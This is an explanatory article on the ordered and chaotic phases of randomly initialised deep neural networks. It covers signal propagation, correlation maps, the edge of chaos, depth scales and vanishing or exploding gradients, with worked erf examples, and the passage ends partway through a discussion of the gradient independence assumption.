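# Ordered and Chaotic Phases of Deep Networks at Initialisation, and the Trade-off Between Trainability and Generalisation

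## What happens to an input in a network that has not been trained?

A deep neural network is a mathematical function that turns an input, such as the pixel values of an image, into an output, such as a guess at what the image shows. It does this through a long chain of simple steps called layers. Before training, the numbers that govern each layer are random. Depending mainly on the scale of these numbers, the network either makes different inputs more and more alike from layer to layer (the ordered phase) or drives similar inputs apart (the chaotic phase). Researchers have used this distinction to explain why some very deep networks never learn anything, and why others learn every training example but fail on new ones.

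The theory starts by following a single input through the layers. This requires one equation, some elementary probability and the assumption that the layers are wide.

### The layer equation

The simplest case is the fully connected network, in which every neuron of one layer feeds every neuron of the next. A neuron in this sense is just a place where the network computes one number. Neuron i of layer l computes

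zᵢˡ = Σⱼ Wᵢⱼˡ φ(zⱼˡ⁻¹) + bᵢˡ

Neuron i in layer l multiplies the output φ(zⱼˡ⁻¹) of each neuron j in the layer below by a weight Wᵢⱼˡ, adds up the products and adds a bias bᵢˡ. The result zᵢˡ is its pre-activation, which the activation function φ, a fixed nonlinear function, turns into the neuron's output. The first layer uses the raw input values in place of the outputs φ(z). Common choices of φ are tanh, an S-shaped curve that maps any number into the range from −1 to 1, and ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. If φ only multiplied by a constant, the whole network would be equivalent to a single layer. The width N is the number of neurons in a layer, and the depth L is the number of layers.

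Before training, a network's weights and biases are random. The standard scheme draws each weight from a Gaussian distribution with mean zero and variance σ_w²/N, where N is the width of the network, and each bias from a Gaussian with mean zero and variance σ_b². Each neuron sums N weighted inputs, and dividing by N keeps the variance of that sum from growing with the width. The theory is about the two settings σ_w² and σ_b².

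### Training and its starting point

Training replaces the network's random weights and biases with useful ones. It needs a set of examples with known answers and a loss, which measures how far the network's outputs are from those answers. The usual method is gradient descent. At each step, the computer calculates the gradient, which is the rate at which the loss would change if each weight or bias changed on its own. It then moves every weight and bias a little in the direction that lowers the loss. The learning rate sets the size of the move. A very small rate makes training slow, while too large a rate makes the steps overshoot, so the loss grows.

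Trainability is whether gradient descent fits the training examples, and in how many steps. Generalisation is accuracy on examples not used in training. Generalisation is the goal, but training minimises the loss on a sample of examples, which Daniely, Frostig and Singer (2016), in *Toward Deeper Understanding of Neural Networks*, describe as a proxy for the loss over the whole distribution the sample came from. The proxy can be poor. In *Deep Information Propagation*, Schoenholz, Gilmer and colleagues (2016) trained tanh networks to 100% accuracy on the training images of two standard datasets, but accuracy on unseen images was 98% for handwritten digits and only 55% for small colour photographs. Xiao, Pennington and Schoenholz (2020), in *Disentangling Trainability and Generalization in Deep Neural Networks*, concluded that trainability and generalisation can conflict in very deep and very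 wide networks.

Gradient descent has to begin somewhere, and it begins from the random network. Why a bad start can ruin it is easiest to see in the formula for the gradient of one weight:

∂E/∂Wᵢⱼˡ = δᵢˡ φ(zⱼˡ⁻¹)

Here E is the loss and δᵢˡ is the rate at which the loss changes with neuron i's pre-activation. Suppose that a picture of a cat and a picture of a dog produce almost the same pre-activations in layer l−1. Then φ(zⱼˡ⁻¹) is almost the same for both, and any update to the weights of layer l or above changes the network's output for both pictures in nearly the same way. Only the weights in earlier layers could still separate the two. But δ for those layers is computed backwards from the output through all the layers in between, and it can shrink to almost nothing or grow enormously in the process. Schoenholz and colleagues therefore proposed a necessary condition for training: information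 about the inputs must be able to pass forward through the random network, and information about the gradients must be able to pass back.

### Why pre-activations in wide layers are Gaussian

Width makes it possible to say something exact about a random network, even though it is only one of infinitely many possible draws.

Take neuron i in layer l and hold the values in the layer below fixed. The neuron's pre-activation is then a bias plus a sum of N products, and each product is small and contains its own independent random weight. By the central limit theorem, a sum of many small independent random terms follows a Gaussian distribution, almost regardless of how the single terms behave. The weights have mean zero, so this Gaussian has mean zero too. To find its variance, square the sum and average over the random weights. Products of two different weights average to zero, because the weights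 are independent; each squared weight contributes σ_w²/N; the bias adds σ_b². That leaves

σ_w² · (1/N) Σⱼ φ(zⱼˡ⁻¹)² + σ_b²

The distribution of each neuron in layer l depends on the layer below only through an average over that layer's N neurons. By the law of large numbers, this average hardly varies from one random draw to the next when N is very large, so we can replace it with its expected value. Every neuron in layer l then follows the same Gaussian.

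Hanin (2021), in *Random Neural Networks in the Infinite Width Limit as Gaussian Processes*, turned this argument into a proof for networks of any fixed depth. Most of the work is in the averaging step, because neurons in the same layer are not independent when they all take input from the same neurons below. The proof has to show that their dependence is weak enough for the law of large numbers to hold. Radford Neal found the Gaussian limit for networks with one hidden layer in the 1990s, but wrongly inferred in his thesis that two neurons are independent because their incoming weights are. Hanin notes that this independence holds only in the limit, not at finite width.

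When the weights are Gaussian, the argument does not need the central limit theorem, because the sum is exactly Gaussian at any width if the layer below is held fixed. Large width is then needed only to stop the variance from fluctuating. Hanin's theorem also covers weights from other distributions, provided that they have the right mean and variance and finite higher moments. The biases must still be Gaussian, because each neuron has only one, and a non-Gaussian bias would make the pre-activation non-Gaussian at any width.

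Real networks have finite width, so it matters how far they are from the infinite-width limit. *Finite-Dimensional Gaussian Approximation for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) gives upper bounds on the distance between a finite network's outputs and their Gaussian limit. Hanin (2022), in *Random Fully Connected Neural Networks as Perturbatively Solvable Hierarchies*, found that departures from the limit grow with the ratio of depth to width.

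### From chaotic recurrent networks to deep ones

Replacing a crowd of neurons by its average is the central move of mean-field theory, which physicists had long used on magnets and other systems with very many interacting parts. In 1988 Sompolinsky, Crisanti and Sommers applied it to a model of the brain. Theirs was a recurrent network, whose neurons feed back onto each other over time instead of feeding a next layer. Crisanti and Sompolinsky (2018), in *Path Integral Approach to Random Neural Networks*, set the model out again thirty years later and traced its type back to work by Amari in 1972:

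dhᵢ/dt = −hᵢ + Σⱼ Jᵢⱼ φ(g hⱼ)

The couplings Jᵢⱼ are random with variance 1/N, φ is an S-shaped function such as tanh, and the gain g sets how strongly each neuron responds. Below a critical gain, the network settles into a steady state. Above it, the activity fluctuates irregularly and indefinitely, and tiny differences in the starting state grow. The equation is deterministic once the couplings are fixed, so the irregularity comes entirely from their randomness. Kadmon (2024), in *Efficient coding with chaotic neural networks*, explains that earlier examples of a system becoming chaotic as one parameter changes had only a few variables, whereas this transition becomes sharp only in very large networks, much like a magnet's phase transition.

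A deep feedforward network is closely related to this recurrent network. Depth plays the role of time, and the weight scale σ_w plays the role of the gain g, because multiplying every coupling by g changes the variance from 1/N to g²/N, which corresponds to the weight variance σ_w²/N. The remaining difference is that a recurrent network uses the same couplings at every moment, while a feedforward network has fresh random weights in each layer.

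Two groups took this step in 2016. *Exponential expressivity in deep neural networks through transient chaos*, by Poole, Lahiri and colleagues, built on the 1988 paper and found an order-to-chaos transition in deep feedforward networks, controlled by σ_w and σ_b. Daniely and colleagues started from the theory of kernels, which are functions that measure how similar two inputs are. They proved that in a wide random network the inner product of two inputs' last-layer outputs approximates a fixed kernel, which can be computed layer by layer from the architecture and activation function. For ReLU networks, the width that guarantees a given accuracy grows with the square of the depth. They also showed that training only the last layer's weights, an easy optimisation problem, is enough to approximate any function in the kernel's function class. Random weights are in that sense a good starting point,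 but this advantage fades as a fully connected network gets very deep, because its kernel approaches a degenerate form whatever the nonlinear activation function.

This line of work is now well established. *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (Huang and Deng, 2026), a review, treats the infinite-width Gaussian limit as a basic solvable model and says that research has moved on to feature learning, the way a network's internal representations change during training. The limit itself describes networks at initialisation, and its best-known extension to training covers a regime in which those representations hardly change.

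### The size of the signal

The first thing the Gaussian limit yields is the fate of an input's size. Let the signal size of layer l be the mean square of its pre-activations, qˡ = (1/N) Σᵢ (zᵢˡ)². In a wide layer this equals the variance of a single neuron, for which there is already a formula. The pre-activations of the layer below are Gaussian as well, with variance qˡ⁻¹, so each of them behaves like √(qˡ⁻¹) times a standard Gaussian variable Z (mean 0, variance 1). Putting that into the variance formula gives

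qˡ = σ_w² E[φ(√(qˡ⁻¹) Z)²] + σ_b²

where E[…] is the average over Z. The recursion starts from q¹ = σ_w² q⁰ + σ_b², with q⁰ the mean square of the input values themselves. All the individual weights have dropped out. The size in one layer determines the size in the next, and the only things that matter are φ and the two variances.

For some activation functions the average has a closed form. One is erf, an S-shaped curve much like tanh, for which *Critical Initialization of Wide and Deep Neural Networks through Partial Jacobians* (2021) gives

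qˡ = (2σ_w²/π) arcsin(2qˡ⁻¹ / (1 + 2qˡ⁻¹)) + σ_b²

Take σ_w² = 1.5 and σ_b² = 0.1, and follow two inputs, one of which arrives with four times the signal size of the other:

| Layers passed | Small input | Large input |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 2.000 |
| 1 | 0.600 | 0.986 |
| 2 | 0.651 | 0.793 |
| 3 | 0.674 | 0.730 |
| 4 | 0.684 | 0.707 |

After four layers the sizes differ by about 3%. Both are approaching q* = 0.691, the value that the recursion maps to itself, and each further layer cuts the remaining gap by more than half. An S-shaped function flattens large values, so an oversized signal loses most of its excess immediately. The biases add σ_b² in every layer, so a small signal cannot shrink to zero.

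Poole and colleagues checked the recursion against simulations of tanh networks with 1,000 neurons per layer, σ_b = 0.3 and three weight variances. The signal sizes they measured in individual random networks fell on the theoretical curves. They also computed how many layers the signal size takes to come within 1% of q*. This number depends on the weight and bias variances but was often four or fewer. The starting size did not affect the final size.

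The value of q* depends on the weight and bias variances. In a tanh network without biases, q* = 0 when σ_w is below 1. Tanh never increases a number's magnitude, so each layer multiplies q by at most σ_w², and q shrinks to zero for every input. When σ_w is above 1, still without biases, small signals grow and large ones shrink until they reach the same nonzero size. Any bias variance above zero guarantees a single nonzero q*, even when the weights are small.

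ReLU does not flatten large values. It sets the negative half of the Gaussian to zero and leaves the positive half unchanged, so the average in the recursion is exactly qˡ⁻¹/2 and the rule becomes qˡ = (σ_w²/2) qˡ⁻¹ + σ_b². When σ_w² is above 2, the signal grows without limit and there is no q*. This is why Schoenholz and colleagues restrict themselves to bounded φ when they claim that q* exists for every choice of variances.

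Where q* exists, the overall magnitude of an input, such as the brightness of a picture, barely affects the signal size after a few layers. Deeper in the network, any remaining difference between two inputs must be in the pattern of pre-activations across the neurons, and the correlation between the two patterns measures how much of that difference is left.

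## How does the similarity between two inputs change with depth?

Send two inputs, a and b, through the same random network and compare their pre-activations in one layer, neuron by neuron. The average product

q_ab = (1/N) Σᵢ zᵢ(a) zᵢ(b)

is large when the same neurons respond strongly, and with the same sign, to both inputs. Dividing it by √(q_a q_b), where q_a and q_b are the two signal sizes, gives the correlation c. It equals 1 when the two patterns of pre-activations agree up to scale, 0 when they have nothing in common, and −1 when one is the negative of the other. Once both signals have settled at q*, the mean squared difference between them is 2q*(1 − c) per neuron. So 1 − c is a squared distance, measured in units of 2q*.

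### The correlation map

Both inputs pass through the same weights and the same biases, and everything below follows from this. Averaging the product zᵢ(a)zᵢ(b) in layer l over the random weights works as it did for the signal size. The bias is the same number for both inputs, so it contributes σ_b² here too, and the average product in layer l is

σ_w² E[φ(u₁) φ(u₂)] + σ_b²

where u₁ and u₂ are the pre-activations that the two inputs produce at one neuron of the layer below. They are Gaussian with variance q* and correlation c. Two independent standard Gaussians Z₁ and Z₂ are enough to build such a pair:

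u₁ = √q* Z₁ and u₂ = √q* (c Z₁ + √(1 − c²) Z₂)

Dividing by q* gives the correlation in the next layer as a function of the correlation in this one:

f(c) = (σ_w² E[φ(u₁) φ(u₂)] + σ_b²) / q*

This is the correlation map. Setting both signal sizes to q* from the start is a mild approximation, because sizes settle within a few layers while correlations take much longer.

At c = 1 the second Gaussian drops out and u₁ = u₂. The numerator is then σ_w² E[φ(√q* Z)²] + σ_b², which equals q* because q* is a fixed point of the recursion for the signal size. So f(1) = 1, meaning that identical inputs stay identical, for every activation function and every pair of variances with a nonzero q*.

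What matters is whether two almost identical inputs stay almost identical, and for that we need the slope of f at c = 1. Only u₂ depends on c, so

f′(c) = (σ_w²/√q*) E[φ(u₁) φ′(u₂) (Z₁ − c Z₂/√(1 − c²))]

For a standard Gaussian Z, integration by parts gives E[Z g(Z)] = E[g′(Z)]. Applied to Z₁, this produces a term with φ′(u₁)φ′(u₂) and another with φ(u₁)φ″(u₂). Applied to Z₂, it produces the φ(u₁)φ″(u₂) term again with the opposite sign, so the two cancel and leave

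f′(c) = σ_w² E[φ′(u₁) φ′(u₂)]

At c = 1 this becomes the stretch factor

χ₁ = σ_w² E[φ′(√q* Z)²]

If 1 − c is small, one layer multiplies it by roughly χ₁. Since 1 − c is proportional to squared distance, χ₁ is also the factor by which a layer multiplies the squared distance between two nearly identical inputs. Poole and colleagues also derive χ₁ directly by adding a small random vector v to the pre-activations of one layer. Neuron i in the next layer then changes by Σⱼ Wᵢⱼ φ′(zⱼ) vⱼ, and averaging over the weights shows that the squared length of the perturbation is multiplied by χ₁.

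The bias cancels out of this second calculation because both inputs receive the same bias, but it still affects χ₁ through q*. Larger biases make the signal larger, which pushes more neurons onto the flat ends of a function like tanh, where φ′ is close to zero. The outputs of those neurons barely change in response to small differences between inputs.

### Why one slope decides the fate of every pair

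The slope at c = 1 matters even for two inputs that start out quite different, because of the shape of f. The nth derivative of f is σ_w² (q*)ⁿ⁻¹ times the average of the product of φ's nth derivatives at u₁ and u₂. At c = 0, u₁ and u₂ are independent, so this average is the square of a single average and cannot be negative. The power series of f therefore has no negative coefficients, a property that *Deep Learning without Shortcuts* (2022) relies on. This means f never decreases and never bends downwards between 0 and 1.

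The curve f meets the diagonal, the line on which a layer would leave c unchanged, at (1, 1). If χ₁ is at most 1 and φ is nonlinear, the curve lies above the diagonal everywhere between 0 and 1, so c rises with each layer and converges to 1. If χ₁ is above 1, the curve lies below the diagonal just before c = 1. At c = 0 it is at or above the diagonal, because f(0) cannot be negative. It therefore meets the diagonal at exactly one point c* below 1, and every layer moves c towards c*.

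*Rapid training of deep neural networks without skip connections or normalization layers* (2021) proves that if every layer applies the same map, any starting similarity strictly between −1 and 1 converges to the same value c*. The proof generalises one by Daniely and colleagues. Convergence is exponentially fast whenever the map's slope at 1 differs from 1.

In the ordered phase, χ₁ is below 1 and c* = 1, so all inputs become alike. In the chaotic phase, χ₁ is above 1 and c* is below 1. The edge of chaos is the boundary between them, where χ₁ = 1. Small differences between inputs stop growing at the last layer, unlike in a recurrent network, so Poole and colleagues call this transient chaos.

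A chaotic network drives two inputs apart only if their similarity starts above c*. It pulls less similar inputs together, up to c*. Near-duplicates and unrelated inputs therefore all end up the same distance from each other, and the network loses the ranking of which pairs were more similar. In *On the Impact of the Activation Function on Deep Neural Networks Training*, Hayou, Doucet and Rousseau (2019) conclude that the output of a chaotic network is discontinuous everywhere in the limit of infinite width and then infinite depth.

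### The phase diagram of a tanh network

In a plot with the weight variance σ_w² on the horizontal axis and the bias variance σ_b² on the vertical axis, the edge of chaos for tanh starts at σ_w² = 1, σ_b² = 0 and rises to the right. The ordered phase lies above and to the left of this curve, where biases are strong relative to weights, and the chaotic phase lies below and to the right.

The two extremes explain this layout. If σ_b is much larger than σ_w, most of what a neuron receives is its bias, which is the same for every input. Bahri, Hanin and colleagues (2023), in *Les Houches Lectures on Deep Learning at Large & Infinite Width*, describe this as the shared bias dominating the weights, so that two inputs converge to a common value. If σ_w is much larger than σ_b, the random weights dominate and reduce the correlation between the two inputs.

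Separating inputs also requires a nonlinearity. In a bias-free network with a linear φ, f(c) = c, so the correlation stays the same whatever the weight variance. Large weights separate inputs because they push neurons into the curved and flat parts of tanh, where two similar pre-activations can fall on different sides of the steep middle.

Poole and colleagues find three regions as the weights grow at a fixed nonzero σ_b. With small weights, c* = 1. Past the edge of chaos, the effects of the weights and biases balance at a c* between 0 and 1, which falls as the weights grow. With very large weights, the biases have little effect and c* is close to 0, so any two inputs become nearly orthogonal.

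For a given σ_b, Hayou and colleagues compute the edge by repeating

q ← σ_b² + E[φ(√q Z)²] / E[φ′(√q Z)²]

until q stops changing, and then setting σ_w² = 1/E[φ′(√q Z)²]. For functions shaped like tanh they prove that an edge exists at every σ_b, so no amount of bias removes the chaotic phase. It only takes larger weights to reach it.

### A worked example

With φ = erf, all of these averages have closed forms. Tirer, Bruna and Giryes (2020), in *Kernel-Based Smoothness Analysis of Residual Networks*, give both of the averages needed here, E[φ(u₁)φ(u₂)] and E[φ′(u₁)φ′(u₂)]. Choose the variances so that q* = 1, and scale the inputs to that size. The map becomes

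f(c) = σ_w² (2/π) arcsin(2c/3) + σ_b²

The condition f(1) = 1 ties the two variances together: σ_b² = 1 − 0.4646 σ_w². The stretch factor is χ₁ = 4σ_w²/(π√5) = 0.5694 σ_w². Three networks on this line, one in each phase and one on the edge, are:

| | σ_w² | σ_b² | χ₁ | c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordered | 1.2 | 0.4425 | 0.683 | 1 |
| Edge | 1.756 | 0.184 | 1 | 1 |
| Chaotic | 2.1 | 0.0244 | 1.196 | 0.232 |

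Start each with a pair of inputs at c = 0.6 and apply f repeatedly:

| Layers passed | Ordered | Edge | Chaotic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.600 | 0.600 | 0.600 |
| 1 | 0.757 | 0.644 | 0.575 |
| 2 | 0.847 | 0.680 | 0.550 |
| 5 | 0.956 | 0.757 | 0.482 |
| 10 | 0.994 | 0.829 | 0.393 |
| 15 | 0.999 | 0.869 | 0.333 |
| 20 | 1.000 | 0.895 | 0.294 |

In the ordered network, 1 − c falls from 0.4 to 0.00014 after 20 layers. Near c = 1, each layer multiplies 1 − c by about 0.683.

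The chaotic network converges more slowly. Its χ₁ is only a little above 1, and after 20 layers c is still some way above c* = 0.232. The stretching is clearer for two nearly identical inputs. If c starts at 0.99, it falls to 0.946 after ten layers, so the squared distance between them grows more than fivefold. If c starts at 0, it rises towards 0.232.

A bias variance of 0.0244, about 2% of the signal size, is enough to hold c* at 0.23 because each layer removes only a small fraction of the existing similarity. Near c = 0 the map is almost a straight line, f(c) ≈ 0.891c + 0.024, so each layer removes about 11% of the similarity and the shared bias adds 0.024. These two effects balance at about 0.22, and the slight upward bend of the true curve raises c* to 0.23.

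A single layer barely changes the correlation between two inputs. *Rapid training of deep neural networks without skip connections or normalization layers* plots the correlation map of one erf layer without biases, and the map is almost indistinguishable from the diagonal. After hundreds of these layers, nearly all initial correlations end up in a small region around 0.

In Poole and colleagues' simulations of random tanh networks, the measured correlations matched the theoretical curves, as the signal sizes had. The correlations typically took about 20 layers to approach c*, compared with about four for signal sizes. The reason for this difference can be seen in the erf example. On the edge, the signal-size recursion has slope 1/3 at q*, so every layer removes two thirds of any error in size, while the correlation map has slope 1 at c = 1. Schoenholz and colleagues iterated the tanh recursions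 from c = 0.6 for many weight variances. Away from the edge, the remaining distance to c* shrank exponentially over many orders of magnitude. The depth scales that limit training are based on this exponential decay.

### Similarity still decays on the edge, but slowly

At χ₁ = 1 the first-order term no longer changes anything, and the next one takes over. Write ε = 1 − c. In the erf example on the edge, the second derivative of f at c = 1 is 0.8, so for small ε one layer gives

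ε_next ≈ ε − 0.4ε²

Taking reciprocals, 1/ε grows by about 0.4 per layer. After l layers 1/ε is therefore close to 0.4l, and

1 − c ≈ 2.5/l

This power law is accurate only at large depth. At layer 20 it gives 0.125, whereas the table has 0.105, because the early layers still affect the value. At layer 100 the map and the power law both give 0.025. In the ordered network, 1 − c would be below 10⁻¹⁶ by that depth, which is less than the rounding error of double-precision arithmetic.

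So the edge does not preserve similarity. Any two inputs still end up alike, but there is no fixed number of layers over which the difference falls by a set factor. Hayou and colleagues prove the 1/l law for a broad class of smooth activation functions, with the constant

β = 2E[φ′(√q* Z)²] / (q* E[φ″(√q* Z)²])

in place of 2.5. (For ReLU the decay is faster, as 1/l².) The constant depends on the position along the edge. For erf it works out as (1 + 4q*)/(2q*²). Moving down the edge to σ_w² = 1.111 and σ_b² = 0.0097, where q* = 0.25, raises it from 2.5 to 16, which means that differences between inputs survive more than six times as deep. Hayou and colleagues show that β grows without limit as σ_b goes to 0 along the edge. The price is that q* goes to 0 as well, so the signal itself fades.

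The results above do not hold at the endpoint of the edge, where σ_b = 0 and σ_w = 1/φ′(0), which is 1 for tanh. There q* = 0, so the argument that every pair of inputs has the same limiting correlation no longer applies. *Correlation flow governs learning at criticality* (Combette, Pustelnik and Venaille, 2026) shows that the limiting correlation still depends on the two inputs, even at infinite depth. The signal size shrinks only as 1/l, and as it shrinks, the neurons operate closer to zero, where φ is almost linear. A linear layer without bias does not change correlations. This result requires φ″(0) = 0, which holds for tanh and sine.

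They tested this with a sine network of width 512 on inputs lying on a torus, grouping pairs of inputs by initial correlation (about −0.5, 0 or 0.5). At the end point, the average correlation of each group stayed close to its initial value. The correlations of all pairs went to a single value in a chaotic network and to 1 in an ordered one. Adding ½ sin² to the activation function, which makes φ″(0) nonzero, made the correlations collapse at the end point too.

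Below σ_w = 1/φ′(0), still with no biases, the limiting correlation also depends on the inputs. Combette and colleagues therefore separate this part of the horizontal axis from the ordered phase. χ₁ is below 1 there and the distances between signals shrink, but the signals shrink at the same rate, so their correlation persists. This is of little practical use because the signal size falls exponentially, and in their simulation rounding error destroyed the correlation after a few dozen layers.

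### What happens to a whole curve of inputs

Comparing two inputs gives one similarity value per layer. Poole and colleagues also followed a continuous circle of inputs through three random tanh networks with different weight variances, again with σ_b = 0.3 and 1,000 neurons per layer. In the ordered phase, the circle contracts around a point. In the chaotic phase, it becomes tangled, as they showed by projecting layers 5 and 10 onto three dimensions.

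Two quantities describe the tangle. One is the length of the curve. Neighbouring points on the circle are nearly identical inputs, so each layer multiplies their distance by √χ₁, and hence the length too. The other is the total angle through which the direction of the curve turns on one trip round, which is one full turn for a circle. Stretching a curve evenly in all directions makes it longer but adds no turning. The nonlinearity adds turning, in an amount set by

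χ₂ = σ_w² E[φ″(√q* Z)²]

which is zero if φ is a straight line. Combining the recursions for length and curvature that Poole and colleagues derived gives a simple rule. If S is the length of the curve in one layer relative to the original circle, and T is its number of full turns, then one layer adds (3χ₂q*/χ₁)S² to T².

In the erf example 3χ₂q*/χ₁ is 2.4 for all three networks, so the only thing that differs between them is how S behaves. After 20 layers:

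| | Length relative to the circle | Full turns |
|---|---|---|
| Ordered | 0.022 | 2.9 |
| Edge | 1 | 7.0 |
| Chaotic | 6.0 | 20.7 |

In the ordered network, S shrinks so fast that the turning, T, stops growing at about 2.9. On the edge of chaos, S stays at 1, T² grows by the same amount every layer, and T grows as the square root of depth. In the chaotic network, S and T both grow exponentially, and T reaches about 125 turns by layer 40.

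In the chaotic phase, a curve's total curvature grows exponentially with depth as the curve gets longer and gains more bends. The sharpness of the individual bends settles at a constant value, because stretching straightens each bend at the same rate as the nonlinearity creates new ones. In pictures, the bends seem to get tighter with depth, which Poole and colleagues attribute to projecting a high-dimensional curve into two or three dimensions. Their simulations agreed with the predicted lengths and curvatures.

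The same stretching also curves the network's decision boundaries. If the last layer separates two classes with a flat boundary, the corresponding boundary at the input layer is a curved surface. Poole and colleagues found numerically that some of its curvatures grow exponentially with the number of layers between the two.

### What "expressive" means here

Poole and colleagues call this property exponential expressivity. Their claim is about which functions a network can compute, and they support it with a theorem and an experiment.

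The theorem concerns networks with one hidden layer of N neurons. Let φ be non-decreasing with a range of R (2 for tanh), and let s be the largest number of times that any one-dimensional projection of the curve's direction changes sign. For any weights, trained or random, the image of the curve in the hidden layer has length at most N(1 + s)R. The theory divides lengths by √N to compare layers of different widths, so the rescaled bound grows only as √N. In a deep chaotic network, the length grows exponentially with depth. A shallow network can therefore match the length of the curves that typical random deep networks produce only if its number of neurons grows exponentially with the deep network's depth.

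The experiment fitted weighted sums of the last-layer neurons of a random network, as functions of position on the circle, to waves of increasing frequency. Deep chaotic networks could reproduce high-frequency waves that shallow ones missed. Widening a network with one hidden layer to 10,000 neurons did not reduce its error at high frequencies.

Depth alone does not make the length of a curve of inputs grow exponentially. In their companion paper, *On the Expressive Power of Deep Neural Networks*, Raghu, Poole and colleagues (2016) proved similar exponential growth for random networks with piecewise linear activation functions such as ReLU, and noted that it is sensitive to the scale of the initial weights. Hanin, Jeong and Rolnick (2021), in *Deep ReLU Networks Preserve Expected Length*, proved that with the standard ReLU initialisation the expected length does not grow with depth and even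 shrinks slightly. The two results are consistent because length grows exponentially only in the chaotic phase, and the standard ReLU initialisation is on the edge of that phase, at χ₁ = 1.

Expressivity in this sense also does not mean that a network performs well at any task. A random chaotic network computes a complicated function that is unrelated to any task. Its complexity shows only that a suitable readout could pick out rapidly varying functions of the input. It does not show that gradient descent will find a useful function, or that such a function would be right on new inputs. There is reason to doubt the function would generalise, because the stretching that gives the curve its many bends also moves near-duplicates as far apart as unrelated inputs. The last layer therefore retains little information about which inputs were close to each other.

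Chaotic networks are also sensitive to small changes in their weights. Poole and colleagues considered a slight change to the weights of one early layer, with the inputs held fixed. The correlation between the old and new networks' pre-activations obeys essentially the same map as the correlation between two inputs. In the chaotic phase, a small change to an early weight matrix therefore grows from layer to layer and can make the network compute a very different function. Training consists of such small changes, and if those in early layers have very large effects on the output, the network has exploding gradients.

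## How deep can a network be and still be trained?

A network in the ordered phase makes all its inputs alike, and one in the chaotic phase erases the information about which inputs were similar, but both processes take a number of layers. Schoenholz and colleagues calculated how many, then trained networks of many depths to find out whether this limits how deep a network can be. Their networks trained up to a depth of about six times the scale over which the correlation between two inputs settles. They derived that scale from theory, but found the factor of six by experiment.

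### Two depth scales

Suppose that the signal size in some layer is slightly off its final value, q = q* + ε. Putting this into the recursion for q and keeping only the terms proportional to ε gives the deviation one layer later:

ε_next = ε (χ₁ + σ_w² E[φ(√q* Z) φ″(√q* Z)])

The number in the outer brackets is the same in every layer, so the deviation shrinks exponentially, as e^(−l/ξ_q), with

ξ_q = −1 / ln(χ₁ + σ_w² E[φ(√q* Z) φ″(√q* Z)])

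This is the depth scale of the signal size. Over ξ_q layers, a deviation falls to 1/e of its starting value, or about 37%.

The correlation works the same way. If c is slightly off c*, one layer multiplies the deviation by the slope of the correlation map at c*, which gives

ξ_c = −1 / ln f′(c*), where f′(c*) = σ_w² E[φ′(u₁) φ′(u₂)]

and u₁ and u₂ have correlation c*. In the ordered phase c* = 1, so this slope is the stretch factor and ξ_c = −1/ln χ₁. As χ₁ approaches 1, its logarithm approaches 0 and ξ_c grows without limit. The same happens from the chaotic side, where c* moves up towards 1 and the slope at c* does too. Just past the edge, that slope is about 2 − χ₁.

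ξ_q stays short at the edge because of the term with φ″. An S-shaped function flattens as it moves away from zero, so φ″ has the opposite sign to φ and the term is negative. This is the flattening that trims an oversized signal. A small difference in pattern pushes some neurons outwards and others inwards, so it gets no such correction. In the erf example on the edge, the φ″ term is −2/3, which leaves a slope of 1/3 for the signal size. The exception is the zero-bias end of the edge. There q* = 0, the φ″ term vanishes and ξ_q diverges as well.

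| erf network | ξ_q (layers) | ξ_c (layers) | 6ξ_c (layers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordered (χ₁ = 0.683) | 0.7 | 2.6 | 16 |
| Edge (χ₁ = 1) | 0.9 | infinite | no limit |
| Chaotic (χ₁ = 1.196) | 1.1 | 9.7 | 58 |

Schoenholz and colleagues checked both formulas by iterating the tanh recursions and fitting exponentials to the remaining distances. They used weight variances from 0.1 to 3.0 and bias variances from 0.01 to 0.3. The fitted scales agreed well with the formulas, and ξ_c diverged at the edge. The check confirms the linear approximation, but it involves no actual networks.

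### Vanishing and exploding gradients

The gradient of a weight in layer l is proportional to δᵢˡ, the loss's sensitivity to neuron i's pre-activation, which the computer works out from the output backwards:

δᵢˡ = φ′(zᵢˡ) Σⱼ δⱼˡ⁺¹ Wⱼᵢˡ⁺¹

To get the typical size of δ, square this and average over the random weights, as for the signal size. The result is

E[(δˡ)²] = σ_w² E[φ′(√q* Z)²] · E[(δˡ⁺¹)²] = χ₁ E[(δˡ⁺¹)²]

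(If the layers differ in width, there is an extra factor, the width of layer l+1 divided by that of layer l.) So the stretch factor also governs the backward pass, because a small change to a weight in layer l produces a small change in that layer's pre-activations, and each later layer multiplies the square of this change by χ₁.

In the ordered phase, squared gradients shrink by a factor χ₁ with each layer back from the output, so the early layers receive almost no signal about the loss. Bengio and colleagues described this problem of vanishing gradients in 1993. In the chaotic phase gradients explode, and at the edge between the phases they keep their size at any depth. For the erf networks, going back 20 layers from the output multiplies the squared gradient by 0.0005 in the ordered network and by 36 in the chaotic one. Going back 100 layers multiplies it by about 3 × 10⁻¹⁷ and 58 million,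 respectively.

The zero-bias end of the edge is again a special case, where Combette and colleagues show that the combined effect of all the layers on a small change still decays as a power of the depth. For tanh, the signal size in layer l is about 1/(2l), so that layer's stretch factor is about 1 − 1/l, and the product of these factors over L layers falls roughly as 1/L.

A second backward recursion tracks pairs of training examples. Each example has its own δ, and the average product of the two δs changes by a factor f′(c) for every layer further back, where c is the correlation of the two inputs. Once c has settled, the factor is f′(c*), so the product decays over ξ_c layers. Schoenholz and colleagues expected this to matter a great deal for training, since similar examples should need similar updates.

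In the ordered phase, the products of two examples' δs shrink at the same rate as the squares of each example's δs, so the gradients of different examples stay aligned and an update moves their outputs together. In the chaotic erf network, each layer of backpropagation multiplies the squares by 1.196 and the products by 0.902. Twenty layers back, the correlation between two examples' δs is about 280 times lower than at the output, so an update to those weights that lowers the loss on one example barely changes the loss on the other.

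### The same weights, used twice

The averaging above treats the weights Wⱼᵢˡ⁺¹ as independent of δⱼˡ⁺¹, but δⱼˡ⁺¹ depends on the pre-activation zⱼˡ⁺¹, which the forward pass computed with these same weights. Schoenholz and colleagues dealt with this by assuming that the backward pass uses a fresh draw of weights. This gradient independence assumption is false for real networks, which use the same weights in both passes.

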